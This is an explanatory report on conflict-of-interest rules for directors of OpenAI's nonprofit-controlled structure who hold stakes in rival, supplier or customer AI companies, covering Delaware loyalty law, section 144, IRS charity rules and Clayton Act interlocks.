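# Conflict-of-interest rules for directors of nonprofit-controlled AI labs who invest in other AI companies

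## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its directors' investments

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and several of the nonprofit's past and present directors have founded, run or owned parts of other AI companies. People who follow OpenAI disagree about whether such interests should bar someone from the board, or whether directors need only disclose them and stay out of related decisions. They also disagree about whether the board itself should decide this. The question came up publicly in March 2023, when Reid Hoffman left the board. Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn, invests in start-ups as a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, and had backed OpenAI since its founding in 2015.

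Hoffman wrote in an online post that he was leaving OpenAI's board mainly because Greylock was funding start-ups that paid for OpenAI's tools. Reuters named Tome, which makes presentations, and Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board* quoted a passage that also named Coda. OpenAI sells other companies access to its models, and that same week it had announced a price of about a fifth of a cent for roughly 750 words. A Greylock partner on the board would have had an interest in both the seller and, through the fund, the buyers. In the longer extracts that NECN carried, Hoffman wondered whether his seat might appear to lead to "differential economic advancement". Presumably he feared that a competitor of Tome would suspect Tome of getting cheaper access or earlier news. He added that the board had been careful about conflicts so far and that leaving would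 prevent any future ones.

Hoffman had also co-founded Inflection AI, which Greylock incubated and which makes a chatbot called Pi. The post mentioned Inflection too, as Fortune (2023) noted, though the sentences that reporters quoted were about Greylock's portfolio. Inflection posed a different problem from Tome, the presentation company, because it stood to gain if OpenAI did badly, whereas Tome needed OpenAI's service to work well and stay cheap.

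Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023), published eight months later, described the departure as less voluntary. People familiar with the situation told the outlet that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it, and that Hoffman was unhappy. One of them said Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, describing the company as largely a way to help its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not respond. The sources were anonymous, the article's writer thought Hoffman should have stayed, and the article appeared two days after the board fired Altman, when many people had an interest in how the board's history was told. Both accounts could be true, since a director can have a real conflict and also be pushed out over it. If Semafor's sources were right, Altman had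 a large say in which of the directors supervising him was too conflicted to stay. The board shrank from nine members to six in the months after Hoffman left.

A similar departure took place in 2018, when Elon Musk left OpenAI's board and the organisation said he was avoiding conflicts with Tesla's work on AI. Hoffman still had a link to OpenAI after leaving its board, because he remained a director of Microsoft, a major partner of OpenAI and one of its biggest investors.

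### How a nonprofit came to control the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) benefits all of humanity. The board later decided that gifts and grants would not cover the cost, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money.

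In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) traced how the nonprofit kept control of its for-profit arm, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and the other partners mostly just supply money. The general partner here was a company that the nonprofit wholly owned. Outside investors and employees accepted a cap on their returns, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. They also signed an agreement under which the nonprofit's board governed the partnership and its charitable purposes came first. The operating agreement of a second subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors therefore controlled the business regardless of how much capital others invested.

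The restructuring of October 28, 2025 replaced most of those arrangements. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with equity now holds the same conventional stock. At the closing, the Foundation had 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the company through special rights, which it alone holds, to appoint every member of the company's board and replace any of them at any time. Its shares alone would not let it dictate much by ordinary voting.

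The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, according to Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, or $167 billion in total, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quoted the newspaper's report in December. The rights are presumably the warrant that OpenAI describes elsewhere, which gives the Foundation more stock if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The nonprofit had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. The newspaper thought the value had almost certainly risen again in 2026, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*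 (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI is considering a stock market listing as soon as 2027.

Nearly the same people govern OpenAI's charity and its company, an overlap that OpenAI says is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 web page critical of OpenAI, calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest, because the same directors have to serve a charitable mission and also seek higher valuations for investors. This conflict would exist even if the directors had no investments of their own, but it strongly affects who is in a position to police their investments.

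### The directors in December 2026

In mid-2026 OpenAI's page listed eight directors. The OpenAI Foundation announced two more in July, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, and added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September, bringing the total to eleven. Nine of them sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. Christiano and Zico Kolter sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings as nonvoting observers. This arrangement originated in the terms OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware.

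Four of the eleven directors belong to the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or stop OpenAI's model releases. The posts in the table come from the Foundation's announcements and from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

| Director | Seats | Main posts outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair of both boards | Co-founder and chief executive of Sierra, an AI start-up; formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce |
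| Sam Altman | Both boards | OpenAI's own chief executive; investor in some 400 other companies |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both boards; safety committee | Chief executive of Quora; formerly chief technology officer of Facebook |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both boards | Oncologist; formerly chief executive of the Gates Foundation |
| Paul Nakasone | Both boards; safety committee | Founder of a national security institute at Vanderbilt University; formerly head of the National Security Agency |
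| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both boards | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners, which BlackRock bought in 2024 |
| Nicole Seligman | Both boards | Chair of The Doe Fund, a New York charity; formerly general counsel of Sony |
| David Vélez | Both boards | Founder, chairman and chief executive of Nubank; formerly a partner at Sequoia Capital |
| Robin Vince | Both boards | Chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY |
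| Zico Kolter | Foundation only; chair of the safety committee | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation only; safety committee | Senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation; founder of the Alignment Research Center |

Many of these posts seem to have little to do with competition in AI, though a bank that spends heavily on AI, as BNY does, could be a customer of OpenAI or its rivals. Most of the argument is about Taylor, D'Angelo and especially Altman. In May 2026 a document in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put Altman's holdings in companies that had done business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

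### Loyalty, conflict, recusal and independence

A director owes the organisation a duty of loyalty, which is a legal duty to put its interests and purpose ahead of personal gain. A conflict of interest exists when another interest could pull the director's judgment away from that duty, whether or not the director has ever done anything wrong. People can therefore discuss Hoffman's conflict without accusing him of anything. Hoffman's post was about how his board seat might look to outsiders, and a charity that depends on public trust has reason to care about appearances even when its directors behave perfectly.

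Recusal is the usual remedy for a conflict that does not force a resignation. The director leaves the discussion and the vote on any matter in which they have an interest, but otherwise serves as normal. Christiano's appointment came with an example, although the recusal happens at the other job. As a government adviser, Christiano will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. Christiano has worked largely on evaluating frontier models in government, so the agency loses one of its specialists on the subject Christiano knows best. Recusal also works only if somebody can say in advance which matters the interest affects. A government agency can easily identify matters related to OpenAI, but OpenAI would find it much harder to identify all matters related to a competing AI company.

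Independence is the hardest of the four terms to define, because a director is always independent of something in particular, and people often don't say what. In mid-2026, OpenAI described all eight of its directors except Altman as independent, including Taylor, who was running an AI start-up. Aprill and colleagues use the word for the 2023 directors who had no interest in OpenAI's for-profit entities. A director could meet that definition while owning half of a competitor. It excludes people who would profit from OpenAI's success at the expense of its mission, a sensible concern for a charity, but not people with the kind of interest Hoffman had in Inflection.

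### The kinds of interest a director can hold

It helps to ask what the other company is to the lab, and then how the director comes to own a piece of it.

A rival stake is a financial interest in a company that competes with the lab. Hoffman's share of Inflection is an obvious example. A director who holds such a stake profits when the lab does worse, and much of what the board hears would be useful to the competitor, including release dates, prices and research results.

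A director who owns shares in a supplier has a financial incentive for the lab to buy more from it and pay higher prices. *OpenAI Report Card* gives the example of Cerebras, a chip company. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras around the end of 2025, when Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held shares in it. Opponents of OpenAI wrote the page, but its account of Cerebras relies on documents from the Musk trial. OpenAI has also held talks about buying power from Helion, a fusion company in which the same critics value Altman's stake at about $1.7 billion. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May about reports of a further plan, for an investment that would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation. Such a deal would greatly increase the value of an early shareholder's stake, even if Helion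 never delivered any power to OpenAI. Altman denies wrongdoing and says he avoids conflicts under the company's rules, according to Outlook Business.

An investor in one of the lab's customers has reason to want the lab to charge low prices or give early access to new models. Greylock's holdings in Tome and Coda are investments of this kind. Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and critics list it among the conflicts for that reason.

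A director's stake in a supplier or customer tends to produce a transaction with a contract, a date and a price, so an outsider can ask whether the price was fair. Fortune pointed out that US securities rules already require companies to tell shareholders about significant dealings with a firm in which a director is involved. A stake in a rival may never produce such a contract. If a director of a lab argues for delaying a product, and a competitor in which the director owns shares gains three months, there is nothing to disclose under those rules and probably no way to show that the shares influenced the director. A customer can also become a rival by starting to train its own models.

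The simplest interest a director can hold in another company is a direct share. The director gains or loses with the company's value but does not necessarily owe the company any duty, and can in principle sell. A founder or executive usually has shares as well as a job and a reputation that depend on the business. An executive, or a founder who sits on its board, also owes that company a duty of loyalty, which selling the shares would not remove. Taylor owes this duty to Sierra, and D'Angelo owes it to Quora.

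Venture partners earn carried interest, a share of the profits from the funds they manage, commonly about 20%. Suppose a fund invests $10 million in a start-up and later sells its stake for $110 million. The partners divide $20 million of the $100 million profit, although nearly all of the original $10 million came from the fund's outside investors. Had the start-up failed, those investors would have borne most of the loss. Funds often calculate carried interest across their whole portfolio, so gains on one company may first have to offset losses on others. The arrangement rewards partners for very large successes, and Hoffman wrote in his post of "future trillion-dollar companies" that people were then building and investing in. It also gives a partner a financial interest in every company the fund owns, including those a colleague chose, and the partner has duties to the fund's investors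 as well. A partner who leaves the firm can continue to collect carried interest from older funds for years.

A passive holding in a fund that somebody else manages is among the weakest conflicts. Anyone with a broad index fund in a pension owns a little of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and it would be unreasonable to call all of those people compromised. But an indirect interest can still matter, depending on its size and on whether the director has any say over the fund. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Altman, who has no direct equity in OpenAI, confirmed in court in May 2026 that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which funds start-ups.

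### Why a charity is different

The shareholders of an ordinary company own it and elect its board. If they think a director is steering contracts towards a private investment, they can vote the director out, sue on the company's behalf, or sell their shares. Because the money is theirs, they can also knowingly accept the conflict if they value the director's experience.

A charity has no owners who could do any of this. Aprill and colleagues stress that its directors owe their duties to the organisation in light of its charitable purposes. OpenAI's purposes are meant to benefit humanity, which cannot meet to oversee the directors. In 2023 the nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove members, which left the board "answerable only to itself", as the November 2023 article *Non-profit motives* put it.

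The 2025 restructuring gave the company ordinary shareholders, but the Foundation chooses its directors. The Foundation can therefore formally supervise the company's board, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on that board. If one of them had a troubling investment, nearly all the people with the power to act would be colleagues on both boards. Investors and employees can apply other kinds of pressure, as the reversal of Altman's firing in November 2023 showed, but they care about the company's value and have no particular reason to defend the charity's purposes. The state comes closest to being an outside owner. The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI before the restructuring went through.

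The harm is also harder to measure. When an ordinary company signs a contract with a chip supplier in which some of its directors hold shares, the main concern is overpaying, and a fair market price largely addresses it. A charity whose purpose is that AGI should benefit everyone could be harmed even at a fair price. Its directors might have favoured a faster build-out of computing power than they would have chosen without the shares, and the price would not show whether they had.

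## What existing law says about directors who invest in rival companies

Most American law on directors' conflicts of interest applies when an organisation makes a deal or a director takes a second post. Merely owning shares in a competitor involves neither, so most of the rules don't cover it. The general duty of loyalty still applies, but it is hard to enforce against a director who has signed no contract and taken nothing that belonged to the organisation.

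Delaware law matters most for OpenAI because the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations. Federal tax law adds rules for charities, and antitrust law restricts who can sit on the boards of competing companies.

### Loyalty and corporate opportunities

Much of Delaware's law on loyalty goes back to a dispute about Pepsi. Charles Guth was president of Loft, which ran a chain of stores with soda fountains and bought large amounts of syrup from Coca-Cola. In 1931 Guth decided Coca-Cola was treating Loft unfairly by refusing it a discount that smaller buyers got. The company that made Pepsi went bankrupt at almost the same time, giving him the chance to acquire its formula and trademark cheaply. He took the stake in Pepsi for himself, then built up the business with Loft's money and facilities.

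In *Guth v. Loft, Inc.* (1939), Chief Justice Layton ruled that Guth, a director of Loft, had taken a corporate opportunity when he acquired shares in Pepsi. A corporate opportunity is a business chance that a director may not take personally because it belongs to the organisation. The court imposed a constructive trust, which treats property as if its holder had been keeping it for someone else, so Loft could claim Guth's Pepsi shares and the profits from them.

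Layton wrote that loyalty "demands that there shall be no conflict between duty and self-interest". Taken literally, this would bar a director from owning any part of a competitor, but the same court was much less strict in 1996. Robert Broz owned all of RFB Cellular, a small mobile phone company in the Midwest, and also sat on the board of a competitor, Cellular Information Systems (CIS). A broker offered Broz a licence to serve another part of rural Michigan. CIS had recently come out of bankruptcy, was selling off licences, and could not have bought this one without its creditors' approval. Broz asked CIS's chief executive and two other directors, who all said CIS wasn't interested, and then bought the licence for $7.2 million. A company that was buying CIS had also wanted the licence, and CIS sued after that company took over.

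The trial court decided that Broz should have put the matter to the full board. Chief Justice Veasey (1996), in *Broz v. Cellular Info. Systems, Inc*, reversed that decision. Veasey set out four conditions from the Pepsi case under which a director may not take an opportunity:

1. The corporation can afford it.
2. It falls within the corporation's line of business.
3. The corporation has an interest in it, or a reasonable expectation of getting it.
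4. Taking it would put the director in conflict with their duties to the corporation.

Courts weigh these factors together, and none settles a case alone. Offering the opportunity to the board first protects a director from later claims, but Delaware law does not require it.

CIS did not argue that merely owning a competitor was a breach. It had known about RFB Cellular throughout, and Veasey wrote that Broz was "entitled to proceed in his own economic interest" where no duty prevented it. This is good evidence that Delaware tolerates a rival stake, even one of 100%, if the board knows about it. It is weaker evidence about charities, because CIS had shareholders who could have objected to Broz's seat, and it complained of losing a particular licence, which is much easier to identify than a slightly worse decision about when to release an AI model.

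Secrecy can affect whether a court finds that a director breached the duty of loyalty. In *Personal Touch Holding Corp. v. Glaubach* (2019), summarised by the law firm Potter Anderson, a director secretly negotiated to buy a building while knowing that the company still wanted it. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the four conditions from *Broz* and found a breach.

Suppose the founder of a new AI lab offers early shares to a director of OpenAI. OpenAI, unlike CIS, can afford the investment, and AI is its line of business. The argument would be about the third condition. If OpenAI's managers had been discussing buying the new lab or partnering with it, the director should probably take the offer to the board. If OpenAI had never shown any interest in such investments, the director could probably keep the shares. For the nine people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, another question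 is whether an opportunity would belong to the charity or to the company.

All of this applies when the director acquires the stake. Shares a director bought before joining the board don't normally give rise to such a claim, however valuable they become.

The duty of loyalty covers more than business opportunities. A director would breach it by passing the lab's release dates to a rival, or by voting against a product to help the rival. Neither breach requires a contract between the two labs, so the duty is an exception to the pattern in the rest of the law. But someone has to prove what the director did and why, and owning shares in the rival isn't enough to prove either. At a charity, the attorney general or a fellow director would usually have to bring the case.

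### Waiving the claim in advance

Under section 122(17) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a corporation may renounce its claim to specified business opportunities, or classes of them, before they arise. It can do this through its charter or a board decision. Start-ups often grant such waivers to venture capital firms, whose partners sit on several boards and could hardly work if each company had a claim on their next investment. Shareholders get the firm's money and advice in exchange for giving up that claim.

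The section covers every corporation formed under the same chapter of the code, so charities have this power too. Whether a charity could sensibly use it depends on how much the charity waives. A narrow waiver might be harmless and could help the charity recruit directors. For example, a charity could let a director keep money in a fund that someone else manages, if the fund's individual investments are too small for the charity to want.

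A waiver for all AI investments would be much harder to defend at the OpenAI Foundation. Its directors would be giving a colleague something that might be worth billions of dollars, with no shareholders to approve it. The gift might also count as an excess benefit under tax law. OpenAI Group could make a better case for a waiver, because it has investors who might gain from a well-connected director. But nearly all the people deciding would also be responsible for the charity.

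Even a very broad waiver would only remove the lab's claim to the opportunity. It would not permit a director to use the lab's confidential information for a rival or to vote with the rival's interests in mind.

### Deals with a company in which a director owns shares

Section 144 of the Delaware Code covers deals between a corporation and its directors or officers. It also covers deals with any other business in which one of them owns shares, holds a post or has some other financial interest. It sets no minimum stake, and it also covers deals by the corporation's subsidiaries. OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras is the sort of deal it covers, because Altman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras.

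The section is a safe harbour, which means that it protects people who meet its conditions and does not forbid anything. If the conditions are met, a court cannot use the conflict as grounds for damages or other remedies against the director. An ordinary company has three ways to meet them:

- **Approval by disinterested directors.** The directors must know the material facts, including any part that the conflicted director played in negotiating the deal. A majority of the disinterested ones must then approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, the approval or recommendation has to come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors.
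- **A vote of disinterested stockholders.** They must have the relevant information and be free from coercion.
- **Fairness.** The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders, whoever approved it.

Nonprofits can't use the second option, a stockholder vote, because section 114 of the Delaware Code leaves it out when applying most of the state's corporate law to them. Only approval by the conflicted director's colleagues can then bring a deal within the safe harbour. Without that approval, the outcome of any challenge depends on whether the deal was fair, which a judge may have to decide years later.

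The section 144 safe harbour does not require a conflicted director to recuse themselves. The director can negotiate the deal, attend the meeting and vote, and the safe harbour still applies so long as enough disinterested directors also voted in favour. The conflicted director also counts towards the quorum.

The section defines a disinterested director as someone who is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. A few hundred dollars of Cerebras stock would presumably not be material, but a large holding would. Listed companies also get a presumption based on stock exchange independence tests, which could matter if OpenAI sells shares to the public.

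Section 144 used to do much less. *Finding Safe Harbor* (Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler, 2020) argued that Delaware adopted it only to stop courts from cancelling deals simply because a director had an interest in them, and that lawyers and judges had gradually read more into it. The legislature strengthened the protection in 2025. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025), the changes took effect on March 25, 2025 and apply to earlier deals too, except in court cases already pending on February 17. That exception covers Musk's federal lawsuit, which dates from 2024, but would not cover a new lawsuit about the Cerebras contract.

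The safe harbour also does not stop a court from enforcing the corporation's charter or bylaws, or an agreement with a governmental authority. If a conflicted deal broke binding terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware or California in its restructuring, a court could still intervene, even if every disinterested director had approved it.

Section 144 does not apply when a director merely holds a stake in a rival, because there is no deal to approve. The director therefore has no safe harbour, and a court would have to apply the general duty of loyalty.

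### The tax agency's model policy

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, publishes a conflict policy that charities can copy when they apply for tax exemption. The IRS's *Sample Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023) is optional, and a note at the top tells organisations to use whatever policy fits them best. Its procedure is more demanding than Delaware's:

1. A director with a financial interest discloses it to the board, along with all the material facts.
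2. The director leaves the meeting while the others discuss and vote on whether it amounts to a conflict.
3. If it does, the director may make a presentation about the deal but must leave again for the discussion and the vote.
4. The chair appoints a disinterested person or committee, where appropriate, to look into alternatives.
5. The board considers whether it could reasonably get a better deal from someone else without a conflict.
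6. If it could not, a majority of the disinterested directors decides whether the deal is fair, in the charity's best interest and for the charity's own benefit.

The minutes then record who disclosed what, who was present, and how the vote went. Directors also sign a statement every year confirming that they have read the policy and agree to follow it. If the board has reason to think that someone hid a conflict, it hears that person's explanation and can discipline them.

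The fifth step is useful for a lab buying computing power. The board has to ask both whether the price from the director's company is reasonable and whether another supplier could do the job.

The definition of a financial interest is weak because it covers an ownership stake in a business only if the charity has a deal with that business or is negotiating one. A director who owned a large part of a competing lab would have nothing to disclose under this wording until the two labs started negotiating a deal. A charity can easily write a broader definition and has good reasons to. The Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023* points out to grantmakers that some conflicts are not financial, since directors can also have personal or political loyalties.

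Charities also report on their conflict policies in Form 990, the annual return. They state whether they have a written policy, whether directors must disclose each year any interests that could cause conflicts, and whether they regularly monitor and enforce compliance. A charity can lawfully answer no to all three questions. Tax law does not generally require these policies, according to the IRS's *Form 990, Part VI* guidance, but charities must make their three most recent returns public. The IRS asks these questions partly because it believes such policies improve tax compliance, according to its *Exempt organization annual reporting requirements*.

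The annual disclosure question is one of the few places in tax law where a director's passive stake in a rival might come up. Whether it does depends on whether the charity's own policy treats such a stake as a possible conflict, and the director discloses it to the charity, not to the public.

Form 990 also has its own definition of an independent board member. In advice to filers, the IRS (2011) told charities they could not substitute another definition when counting independent members. The form's tests concern pay from the charity and certain transactions with it or its affiliates, so a stake in a rival company would not stop a director from counting as independent.

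### Penalties for insiders who take too much

Section 4958 of the tax code penalises excess benefits, which arise when an influential insider gets more from a public charity than the charity gets in return. The insider must repay the excess and pay a tax of 25% of it. An insider who doesn't correct the transaction in time owes a further tax of 200% of the excess. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can also owe a smaller tax. A board can make a deal easier to defend by having people without a conflict approve the terms beforehand, comparing the terms with similar deals elsewhere, and recording its reasons.

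Whether there is an excess benefit depends on price, so a fairly priced deal produces none, even if the director's shares were the real reason for it. A company counts as an insider itself only if insiders own more than 35% of it, so overpaying a company in which a director has a small stake does not automatically trigger the tax. The IRS would have to argue that some of the money indirectly benefited the director.

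The rules are stricter for private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company. Section 4941 taxes most financial dealings between such a foundation and its insiders, even when the price is fair. Section 127 of Delaware's corporation law requires a private foundation to avoid these taxes unless its charter opts out, so breaking the tax rule can also break Delaware law.

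Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation appears not to be a private foundation. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed Form 990 for years, and the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) exclude private foundations from that return. If the Foundation became a private foundation, a contract with a company mostly owned by one of its directors could be unlawful at any price. A director's small stake in a company would still usually not trigger this prohibition, because the 35% threshold also determines which companies count as insiders under section 4941.

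### Whether California's rule reaches OpenAI

California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, sets demanding conditions for a charity's transactions in which a director has a material financial interest. Under section 5233 of its Corporations Code, unless the attorney general or a court approves the deal, the charity must show that it acted for its own benefit and that the terms were fair. The board must also have approved the deal without counting the interested director's vote, after looking into whether the charity could reasonably have got better terms.

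Section 5233 probably does not bind the OpenAI Foundation. It is written for nonprofit public benefit corporations formed in California, and courts generally judge directors' duties under the law of the state where the corporation was formed. California's attorney general has authority over charitable assets in the state, including those of charities formed elsewhere, which helps explain why California had a say in OpenAI's restructuring. The attorney general could use that authority to negotiate similar safeguards. Even if section 5233 applied, it would make little difference to a director's passive stake in a rival, because it also depends on a transaction.

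### Serving on the boards of two competitors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, comes closest to an outright ban. It appears in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title and prohibits anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. An officer is defined as someone the board elects or chooses. Holding both posts is itself the violation, even if it harms no one, and recusal does not cure it.

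Small companies and small overlaps are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) put the main threshold at $54,402,000, and each corporation must have more than that in capital, surplus and undivided profits. The ban also does not apply in any of these cases:

- Either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200 a year.
- Either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales.
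- Each company's competing sales are less than 4% of its total sales.

If holding posts at two companies becomes unlawful because the companies grow or start to compete, the director has a year to leave one of the posts.

Section 8 does not require a company's shares to be publicly traded. It refers to "any two corporations", apart from banks, and its thresholds depend on money and sales. The Justice Department has also acted against an interlock involving a private company, Epic Games. The law firm Cadwalader's *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws’ Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* notes that the department had two directors whom Epic shared with the Chinese company Tencent leave Epic's board. Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) likewise warned private companies as well as public ones. Meyer's Fortune article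 *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (2023) said instead that section 8 covers only companies with publicly traded shares, and so did not apply to start-ups such as OpenAI and Inflection.

The sales exemptions in section 8 of the Clayton Act help explain why start-ups often escape it. A new company may have almost no revenue. A very large company can also be exempt if its competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales. With $200 billion in annual sales, it could sell almost $4 billion of competing products and stay under that limit. These exemptions would not cover two large companies that both mainly sell AI models.

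For OpenAI's current board, the more realistic questions concern Taylor, who runs Sierra, and D'Angelo, who runs Quora, because both companies sell AI products. Whether section 8 applies would depend on how much those products compete with OpenAI's and what percentage of each company's sales they make up, not on how much stock Taylor or D'Angelo owns.

The US government took a broad view of section 8 in Musk's lawsuit. Musk alleged that Hoffman had illegally served on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft from March 2017 to March 2023. The complaint made a similar claim about Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who was a nonvoting member of OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. OpenAI and the other defendants replied that there was nothing left to decide because both had left OpenAI's board.

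The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (January 2025) disagreed that a director's resignation by itself ends a claim. The violation might happen again, and a company that obtained a competitor's secrets through a shared director may still have them. The agencies relied on an earlier case that the appeals court allowed to continue even though the director had resigned and promised under oath to avoid such posts in future. They took no position on the facts Musk alleged.

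The agencies also argued that a company can break the law by placing an agent on a competitor's board, and that calling someone an observer doesn't necessarily prevent a violation. On this view, a venture capital firm that sent different partners to the boards of competing companies could still have an interlock if the firm itself was serving as a director through them. Christiano and Kolter attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as observers, so the same reasoning could apply if either took a senior post at a competitor.

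Such a filing advises a court and does not change the law. Two of the Federal Trade Commission's own members, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported the filing but would have left out the argument that interlocks can also break a broader federal ban on unfair competition (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Under that argument, the ban could cover arrangements that section 8 does not.

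An ordinary shareholder does not count as a director under any of these theories. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers share purchases, but it exempts those made solely for investment and is an unlikely basis for a case against someone with a small personal stake.

### A director with 2% of a rival

Suppose a director of OpenAI owns 2% of a competing lab, a stake worth $1 billion. The director bought it before joining the board and has no job, board seat or representative at the other lab. A year later, that lab offers to license some of its technology to OpenAI Group.

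| Rule | While the director only owns the shares | Once the rival proposes the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Applies: the director may not use OpenAI's secrets or vote to help the rival | Applies, and the director should disclose the stake |
| Corporate opportunity | No claim, because the purchase came before the board seat | No change |
| Section 144 | Does not apply | Protects the deal if informed, disinterested directors approve it, or if it is fair |
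| IRS sample policy, if adopted | No disclosure under the standard definition | Disclosure, then leaving for the discussion and vote |
| Form 990 | Annual disclosure to the charity, if its policy covers rival stakes | Probably no separate public report for a 2% stake |
| Section 4958 | Does not apply | Possible tax, if OpenAI overpays and the excess benefits the director |
| Section 4941 | Does not apply to a public charity | Still does not apply; at a private foundation, 2% would usually be too little |
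| California's section 5233 | Does not apply | Probably does not bind a Delaware charity |
| Clayton Act, section 8 | Does not apply to a mere shareholder | Still does not apply |

Now suppose OpenAI Group pays $500 million for a licence with a fair price of $400 million. The director's 2% share of the extra $100 million is $2 million. If the IRS could treat that as an excess benefit from the charity, the director would owe a first tax of $500,000, and a second tax of $4 million if they failed to correct the excess benefit. The IRS might struggle to treat it that way, because the payment comes from OpenAI Group and goes to a company that is 98% owned by other people.

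But the licence could be worth far more to the director than $2 million. If investors took it as a sign that the rival's technology was excellent and valued the rival 10% higher, the director's shares would gain $100 million, even if OpenAI had paid the right price. Section 144 and the IRS sample policy at least ensure that other directors review the deal knowing about the stake.

The director could make the same $100 million without any licence. Perhaps OpenAI is deciding whether to publish a new training method, the director argues for publishing it, and the rival adopts it and rises 10% in value. Of the rules in the table, only the duty of loyalty would restrain the director, and somebody would have to show that the shares had influenced the argument. That would be very difficult, because a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity has good reasons to publish its research.

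## Three views on what the rule should be

Few legal rules apply to a director who simply owns part of a rival, so each lab has to decide how to handle such investments. Most people who have written about the problem take one of three positions. Some would make the director choose between the board seat and the investment. Others would let the director stay, provided they disclose the stake and leave the room when it is relevant to the discussion. A third group mainly objects to directors judging one another's interests, and wants people outside the board to be able to check the decision.

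Many of the arguments for the first two positions come from interviews that Meyer published in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman. Meyer asked about three venture capitalists on the boards of ordinary companies (Hoffman at Microsoft, Marc Andreessen at Meta and John Doerr at Alphabet), so some of the answers need adjusting for a lab that a charity controls.

### Make the director choose

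Nell Minow, vice chair of the corporate governance firm ValueEdge Advisors, thought Andreessen, Doerr and Hoffman should each decide which enterprise took priority and "give the other seat to someone who can be independent and objective". Andreessen's firm had joined funding rounds for OpenAI, Mistral AI and Character AI, which all compete with Meta. Doerr chaired Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Together AI, which competes with Google's cloud business. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection, whose chatbot competed with Microsoft's Copilot, and sat on the board of Tome, whose presentation tool competed with PowerPoint.

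Minow didn't think recusal could deal with this, because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy". A director who owns a building that the company wants to rent can leave the meeting for that item, but a director who owns part of a competing AI lab would have to leave far more often. The lab's computing budget, prices, hiring and the length of its safety tests all affect how far ahead of the competitor it gets. There would be little point in having a director who left for all of these, and one who stayed would spend most of the meeting voting on decisions that affect their own investment. The argument is stronger for OpenAI than for Microsoft, which has plenty of business that has little to do with AI.

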